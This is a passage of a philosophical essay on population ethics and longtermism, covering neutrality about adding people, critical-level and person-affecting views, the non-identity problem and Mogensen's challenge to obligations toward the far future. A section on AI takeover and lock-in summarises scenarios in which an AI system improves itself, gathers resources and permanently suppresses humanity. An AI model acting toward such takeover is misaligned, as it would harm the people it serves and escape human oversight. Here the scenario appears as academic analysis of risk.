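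Chappell also applies neutrality to time within a single life. If extra good years were only on a par with not having them, an early death would do no harm, which nobody believes. This comparison is less convincing than the barren rock example, because a person who dies early loses something they would have had, while a person who never exists loses nothing, and that difference is what attracts people to neutrality. One commenter replied to the barren rock example that people who exist usually want humanity to continue, and that much of what they do would lose its meaning if it didn't, so neutrality recommends an empty future only where nobody has such wishes. This reply covers most realistic cases, but it makes the value of utopia depend entirely on what an earlier generation happened to want.

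*Puzzles for Some*, a reply to Chappell, goes further than Setiya and denies that we need a single ranking of all possible populations by their overall welfare. Its author is willing to judge particular worlds when they are described concretely. MacAskill's inference doesn't work against someone who holds this view. But longtermists want to compare very large populations that differ in size and membership, and a view that offers only case-by-case judgments gives them little help.

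### From better lives to more lives

Even if MacAskill is right that neutrality is false, only fairly modest conclusions follow. In both of his arguments, the two outcomes that we confidently rank contain the same number of people. One argument compares one child with another, and the other compares ten billion people at 80 with ten billion others at 40. The judgment that the outcome with the happier people is better is just Q, and views that disagree sharply about the value of extra lives all accept Q.

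One of these is the critical-level view, on which adding a person makes an outcome better if their welfare is above some fixed level and worse if it is below. The value of a population is the sum of each person's welfare minus that critical level. When two populations are the same size, this subtracts the same amount from both totals, so it cannot change their ranking. But suppose there are ten people at level 50 and we can add one at level 5. The total rises from 500 to 505, so the Total View counts this as an improvement. The average falls from 50 to about 46, so the Average View counts it as a loss. With a critical level of 10, the value falls from 400 to 395, which is also a loss. The case of the child with migraines does not help us choose among the three views, because it compares equal numbers of people and they all rank the outcomes the same way.

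MacAskill needs to choose among these views because he wants future civilization to be large as well as happy. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, quotes MacAskill's claim that if future people are well off enough, a civilization twice as large is twice as good. On the Average View, however, doubling the population at the same level of welfare adds no value.

MacAskill also appeals to symmetry to argue that extra lives have value. It would be bad to create someone whose life contained nothing but extreme suffering, so he asks why it should not be good to create someone whose life is wonderful. He thinks that any argument for the first claim would be a good argument for the second. This is too strong. The forum post *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* gives the counterexample that suffering is bad for someone who exists, whereas the absence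 of a happy person deprives nobody. Pummer's view, on which happiness permits us to create a life but suffering requires us not to, also offers a way to defend the first claim without the second.

MacAskill also cites a survey by Caviola and colleagues (2022), in which people were as positive about a new happy person as they were negative about a new unhappy one. The *Critique* points out that the same study contains less symmetrical results. On average, respondents thought that a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one for its existence to be better than its non-existence. In a pilot study, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would have to contain before they would create it with ten suffering people in it. The median answer was equivalent to a hundred happy people for each suffering one. These answers suggest that many people give suffering far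 more weight than a simple sum of well-being would, but they don't support neutrality, since if happy lives counted for nothing, no number of them would be enough.

Bramble tries to show that extra lives have no intrinsic value. Imagine a wand that creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe so remote that no one could ever contact them. If each new happy life has intrinsic value, you pass up an enormous amount of good by not waving the wand, but it doesn't seem to Bramble that you do anything bad. One could reply that failing to do good isn't always wrong, but the usual excuse is that doing good requires some sacrifice, and waving the wand requires none. So the example has some force, though intuitions about trillions of beings we could never meet may be weak evidence.

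MacAskill ends up close to the Total View without quite adopting it. He is uncertain which theory is right, so he weights each theory's implications by how likely he thinks the theory is to be true. He reports that Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves have found that this leads to a low but positive critical level. As a simplified example, suppose you are 80 per cent confident in the Total View and 20 per cent confident in a view with a critical level of 10, and you can measure value on the same scale under both. A new life at level *w* is worth *w* on the first view and *w* − 10 on the second, so its expected value is *w* − 2, and you should act as though the critical level were 2.

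The *Critique* objects that the analysis seems to leave out views on which bad lives make the world worse but good lives don't make it better. If such a view gives every good life a value of zero, adding it to the example would shrink the expected benefit of a new life but not turn it into a loss. To reverse the result, we would need to give significant weight to theories on which the suffering within a generally good life counts heavily against creating it.

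Plant (2023), in the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, notes that a view with a low critical level is practically identical to the Total View, and that the case for longtermism weakens as the level rises. The defence of the Total View takes about four pages of the book. MacAskill mentions that he and 28 other philosophers signed a statement saying that implying the repugnant conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant replies that many philosophers still regard the Total View as a non-starter.

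### Whose lives go better?

Plant also uses the fragility of identity to argue against MacAskill's third premise. If we adopt some policy, Angela will never exist and Bob will exist instead. This isn't better for Angela, and Plant thinks that existing is never better for a person, so it isn't better for Bob either. The same is true of everyone in the far future. It seems to follow that we cannot make future people's lives go better, and can only replace one set of people with another.

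The natural reply is that "their lives" can mean the lives of whoever exists, just as "her child" can mean whichever child the 14-year-old girl ends up having. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, and Wolfendale applies it to talk of preserving the environment for "those that come after us". The third premise is true on this reading, because if we prevent severe climate change, the people who exist in the far future will live better than the people who would have existed otherwise.

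But this is also the sense in which Parfit's general always makes his the winning side, and reading the third premise this way leaves a gap between the premises. MacAskill supports the claim that future people count with a version of the broken glass example, which shows that harm to a particular person matters however far off it is. It doesn't show that we have the same reason to bring about happier people in place of others, which the third premise now requires. The No-Difference View would close the gap. On a Two-Tier View, the case for longtermism would still hold but be weaker. The *de dicto* reading is also clear only when the number of people is fixed. If one policy leads to ten billion people with a welfare level of 80 and another to twenty billion at 70, it isn't obvious whether "their lives" go better under the first.

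The reply also creates a problem for MacAskill. Wolfendale offers it as a defence against him, distinguishing what we owe to whoever will exist anyway from what we supposedly owe to people who will exist only if we create them. If a climate policy makes the future better for whoever lives then, a person who is neutral about adding people can agree that it does, and the policy no longer counts against neutrality. MacAskill therefore has reason to defend the third premise differently, by saying that the world with Bob in it is better even though it isn't better for Bob. Plant accepts that the Total View allows him to say this, but objects that a premise which depends on the Total View is controversial.

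## What follows for the long-term future and for AI

Longtermists want people to exist in the distant future and to live well. The first aim requires preventing extinction, and the second requires a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good civilization is while it survives. A longtermist could care about only one of these aims. The philosophy index PhilPapers notes that longtermism could be true even if preventing extinction had no special value, because what is best for the long-term future may be that later generations have better lives. The non-identity problem supports the two aims to very different degrees.

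### Four futures compared

Suppose our actions now will lead to one of four futures, and nobody who lives in one would live in any other. In the flourishing future, ten billion people live at a welfare level of 80. In the mediocre future, ten billion people live at 40. The empty future has no one in it. In the miserable future, ten billion people live at −20, so their lives are not worth living.

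Person-affecting views are often about what we may do when we create people, but we can also use them to rank outcomes. Bad lives make an outcome worse on the wide view in this table, as they do on most such views.

| Futures compared | Narrow view | Narrow view that counts bad lives | Wide view | Total View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing and mediocre | Neither is better | Neither is better | Flourishing is better | Flourishing is better by 400 billion |
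| Mediocre and empty | Neither is better | Neither is better | Neither is better | Mediocre is better by 400 billion |
| Empty and miserable | Neither is better | Empty is better | Empty is better | Empty is better by 200 billion |
| Mediocre and miserable | Neither is better | Mediocre is better | Mediocre is better | Mediocre is better by 600 billion |

On the plain narrow view, the miserable future is no worse than the empty one, because nobody in it would otherwise have been better off. Few people can accept this, so those drawn to narrow views tend to add that bad lives make an outcome worse. They can then condemn the miserable future, but they still can't say that the flourishing future is better than the mediocre one, which is the same comparison as Depletion on a larger scale. Anyone who is sure that Depletion makes things worse therefore has a reason to give up both kinds of narrow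 view.

Someone who moves to a wide view need not accept the Total View. They can rank the flourishing future above the mediocre one and still think that an empty future is not in itself a loss. To show that extinction would be worse than the mediocre future, a longtermist has to refute neutrality about adding people. MacAskill thinks the non-identity cases also refute neutrality, but they don't if Setiya is right about parity.

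Even on the Total View, improving the future we get if we survive may matter more than preventing extinction. Suppose civilization has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve a tenth of the value it could have achieved. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 10 per cent, while making the surviving civilization as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. MacAskill argues along these lines in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays. This emphasis makes his case depend less on the value of extra lives and more on the claim that it is better for happier people to exist in place of others.

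Parfit's best-known argument about extinction is separate from the non-identity problem. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

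With a population of eight billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. If only these deaths mattered, the step from peace to the first war would be 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit's ranking therefore depends on the value of later generations existing. Q doesn't establish that value, because it only compares outcomes with the same number of people, and the two wars lead to different numbers. One could therefore accept the No-Difference View and reject Parfit's ranking. Even someone who is neutral about happy lives could accept the ranking, since Parfit thought that people who care most about science, art and moral progress had their own reason to agree with him.

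### AI takeover and lock-in

The last of MacAskill's three premises, that we can make future people's lives go better, depends on our actions having lasting effects. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) look for "persistent states", conditions that the world would probably stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. If two such states differ in value and the world has not yet settled into either, changing the odds that it enters one rather than the other has effects that don't fade.

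Extinction is a clear example, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. The other main example in the paper is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In a takeover scenario, an AI system improves itself repeatedly, seeks resources and security to achieve its goals, and eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. In an entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers make rebellion impossible, and before the ruler dies he hands control to an AI successor with the same goals. Software doesn't age and can copy itself, so in either scenario one set of goals might govern civilization for as long as it lasts.

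A large population would still exist under an entrenched dictator, so preventing entrenchment is like choosing the flourishing future over the mediocre or miserable one. On a wide view this is an improvement, but on a narrow view that counts bad lives, it is one only if the dictator's subjects would have lives worse than nothing.

AI takeover is harder to classify. In his book, MacAskill treats it mainly as a change in civilization's course, because the AI systems would carry on a civilization of their own. Greaves and MacAskill add that such a civilization might settle other stars and create an enormous workforce, and that the workers might have moral status even if nearly all of them were AIs. The classification then depends on whether these AIs have any welfare. If they do, it matters how well their lives go, and takeover belongs with entrenchment. If they feel nothing and no humans survive,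 then for anyone who cares about well-being the result is the empty future, even if the AIs remain active. A person with a wide view would object to that result only because of the harm done to people alive at the time.

Greaves and MacAskill believe this part of their case holds on most plausible views in population ethics, because it is about improving lives in a future population of roughly fixed size. They dismiss narrow views as implausible because such views can't compare futures with different people in them. Wide views typically match everyone in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare the pairs. Greaves and MacAskill expect these views to agree with the Total View about AI catastrophes.

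But the two views can disagree when the populations differ a lot in size. Suppose ten billion people would live at welfare level 80 without a takeover, and a trillion digital minds would live at level 1 with one. The totals are 800 billion and one trillion, so the Total View ranks the takeover higher. On a wide view, ten billion of the digital minds count as 79 points worse off than their counterparts, and the other 990 billion add nothing, so the takeover is much worse. A takeover could plausibly change the size of the population by many orders of magnitude, so the assumption of a fixed size matters a good deal.

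Preventing extinction might make things worse if the future will contain more misery than happiness. The AI cases avoid this problem, because moving a civilization that will exist anyway from −20 to 40 is good on every view in the table except the plain narrow one.

### People who will exist anyway

Two further arguments for working on AI risk avoid the non-identity problem because they appeal to people whose existence doesn't depend on our choice. One is that an AI takeover could kill people who are alive now. Even a narrow person-affecting view counts those deaths as bad, though how much effort this justifies depends on how many deaths that effort can be expected to prevent.

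As a deliberately cautious estimate, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1 per cent, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. On their main estimate of the number of future beings, 10<sup>24</sup>, every $100 spent this way is as valuable as saving a trillion lives. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, the billion dollars would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Spending it on bednets against malaria, at about $4,000 per life, would save 250,000. But Greaves and MacAskill also report that experts tend to put the risk between 1 and 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the billion dollars would save 800,000 lives in expectation, over three times as many as the bednets. So someone with a narrow view could have good reason to fund work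 on AI safety, but would have to compare it with other ways of saving lives and might reasonably change their mind as the estimates changed.

Carl Shulman's argument is more ambitious because he tries to restore concern for the far future itself. He addresses the view that only people who will exist whatever we choose should count. Plant has used this view to argue for helping existing people and other long-lived animals now, on the grounds that almost everyone in the far future will exist only because of our choices. Shulman replies that very large numbers of people in the far future might exist whatever we choose.

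The simplest possibility is that people alive today will still be alive in the far future. If advanced technology greatly extends life within the next few decades, a catastrophe would deprive them of far more than an ordinary lifespan. A 1 per cent chance of living another 100,000 years is worth 1,000 years in expectation, compared with the 40 or so that an average person has left. Existing people might also copy their minds. If each copy counts as the same person as the original, a handful of people could become a vast population without anyone new coming into existence. But some philosophers hold that a person who splits in two ceases to exist. On that view the copies are new people, so the argument does not apply to them.

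Shulman's third possibility involves aliens. Nothing we do can affect a distant planet before light from here could reach it, so the beings who live there until then will exist whatever we choose. If they live long enough, our descendants may have time to reach them and treat them well or badly. On this view, our descendants would then matter only because of what they did to the aliens, which is very different from what most longtermists have in mind.

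These possibilities are speculative, and Shulman accepts that less is at stake in them than if everyone counted. Considering life extension also leads to different recommendations from ordinary longtermism. Nick Bostrom, who made a similar argument about it in 2003, pointed out that a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the danger of catastrophe against the chance that people now alive will survive to benefit. On the Total View, delaying a technology by a century to make it safer sacrifices very little of the future's value, but people who would die during that century could lose nearly all of the life they might otherwise have had.

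### Whether we must choose the better future

Even if the flourishing future is better than the mediocre one, we might not be obliged to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish axiological strong longtermism, the view that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are, from deontic strong longtermism, the view that these effects matter most to what we ought to do. To get from the first to the second, they argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think decisions about charitable spending and careers meet these conditions.

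In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts the claim about what is best but doubts that any sound argument leads from it to an obligation, at least where the aim is to raise the average well-being of future people. The paper answers a 2019 draft of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which relied on the simpler principle that personal prerogatives and moral constraints tend to become insignificant when enough value is at stake.

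Mogensen's first counterexample is T. M. Scanlon's Transmitter Room. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him however many viewers this would annoy. Mogensen argues that with enough viewers, leaving Jones where he is would be the better outcome, even though it still seems that we ought to free him. It would be better to spare a large number of people a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, and better still to spare an even larger number something milder again. After enough steps, the harm is as mild as missing part of a football match. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), it is better to spare enough viewers that harm than to free Jones.

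This is a problem for the simple principle, but Mogensen doesn't think it settles the matter, because the benefits at stake in the far future are not trivial. Greaves and MacAskill also reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to any other particular person's prospects, but may still have been obliged to fight because of the total good at stake.

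Mogensen's main argument is about a woman called Hiroko, who faces one of three choices:

- She can conceive now and have a child who will be born blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will be sighted.
- She can have a child who will be born blind, or have no child.
- She can have a sighted child, or have no child.

Mogensen assumes blindness lowers well-being and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. He also assumes Hiroko will be equally well off whatever she does. Most of us think it is permissible for her to have the blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than the sighted one. Why, then, would it be wrong to have the blind child rather than the sighted one?

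This isn't a proof, because permissibility doesn't always carry over from one pair of options to the next. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a life at great personal risk, and you may play video games rather than take that risk, but you may not break the promise just to play video games. Mogensen argues that such exceptions need an explanation, and he finds none for Hiroko. Personal sacrifice can't explain it, because her case involves none. Nor can the fact that waiting is better, because having a happy child may also be better than having none, and she isn't obliged to do that. Harman's explanation is that Hiroko could provide similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen answers that a doctor who can save only one of two patients need not choose the one who will recover painlessly.

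His own explanation, which anticipates Pummer's, is that the good in a life we could create, however great, is only a permitting reason to create it. He considers adding a requiring reason not to create lives that are worse than nothing.

Hiroko's choice concerns one child, whereas far more is at stake in the long-term future. To test whether this difference matters, Mogensen supposes that Hiroko faces the same choice again and again. If she may decline to wait once, it seems that she may decline every time, and may decide in advance to do so. The gap in value between always waiting and never waiting grows without limit as the choice is repeated. If she may still choose never to wait, the size of the stakes can't by itself create an obligation.

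Mogensen adds that Hiroko's case may be unusually favourable to longtermists. People who think she must wait to avoid having a blind child rarely think that a woman must wait to have a child with better than normal senses. Yet future generations will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so improving their average well-being will mostly mean replacing people who do well with people who do even better.

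None of this justifies doing nothing. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Southan points out that the good of the far future may be important enough to excuse us from some duties to people alive now. If we choose not to pursue that good, we still have those duties.

The most direct reply to Mogensen is that Hiroko must wait. Many people are more confident of this than of any theory about how permissions combine, and Wolfendale's idea of a conditional obligation, which would bind Hiroko only if she has a child, may explain why she must wait. The comparison with the doctor doesn't clearly count against this. Both patients have a claim to be saved, so fairness is a reason not to pass over the one who faces a painful recovery. Hiroko has no similar reason to favour the child who will be worse off, because no possible child has a claim to be created.

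The repetition step is also open to doubt, because an act can be permissible each time without the whole pattern being permissible. Most of us think, for example, that we may turn down any particular request from a charity, but that someone who turned down every request throughout a comfortable life would be acting wrongly. Mogensen says that the choice stays alike in all relevant respects, but how often Hiroko has already declined to wait may itself be relevant. This reply requires accepting that past choices about creating people can change present obligations, which Thornley counted against some wide views.

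Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Governments clearly ought to take significant action against it, but nearly all of the expected damage will fall on people whose existence depends on the policy chosen. If we are never obliged to bring about happier people in place of others, concern for well-being may create no obligation to prevent most of that damage, a conclusion they call clearly incorrect. Mogensen could still base some obligations on, for example, the harm to people already alive or the risk that some later lives will be worse than nothing. But these would not cover the large majority of later people, whose lives would be good, only worse than the lives of those who could have existed instead. If we judge that we ought to prevent this outcome too, Mogensen's view is too weak.

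However, the climate example doesn't establish *strong* longtermism, because an obligation to act needn't outweigh our other obligations. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, so the examples may be unlike a choice between helping people now and helping the far future. Their paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues against the strong thesis as stated in that chapter, because distant people already have rights against us but weaker ones than living people have. On this view, the living come first when equally weighty interests conflict, but a grave threat to distant people can still outweigh a trivial benefit to us, and improving the far future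 can still be one of our main priorities.
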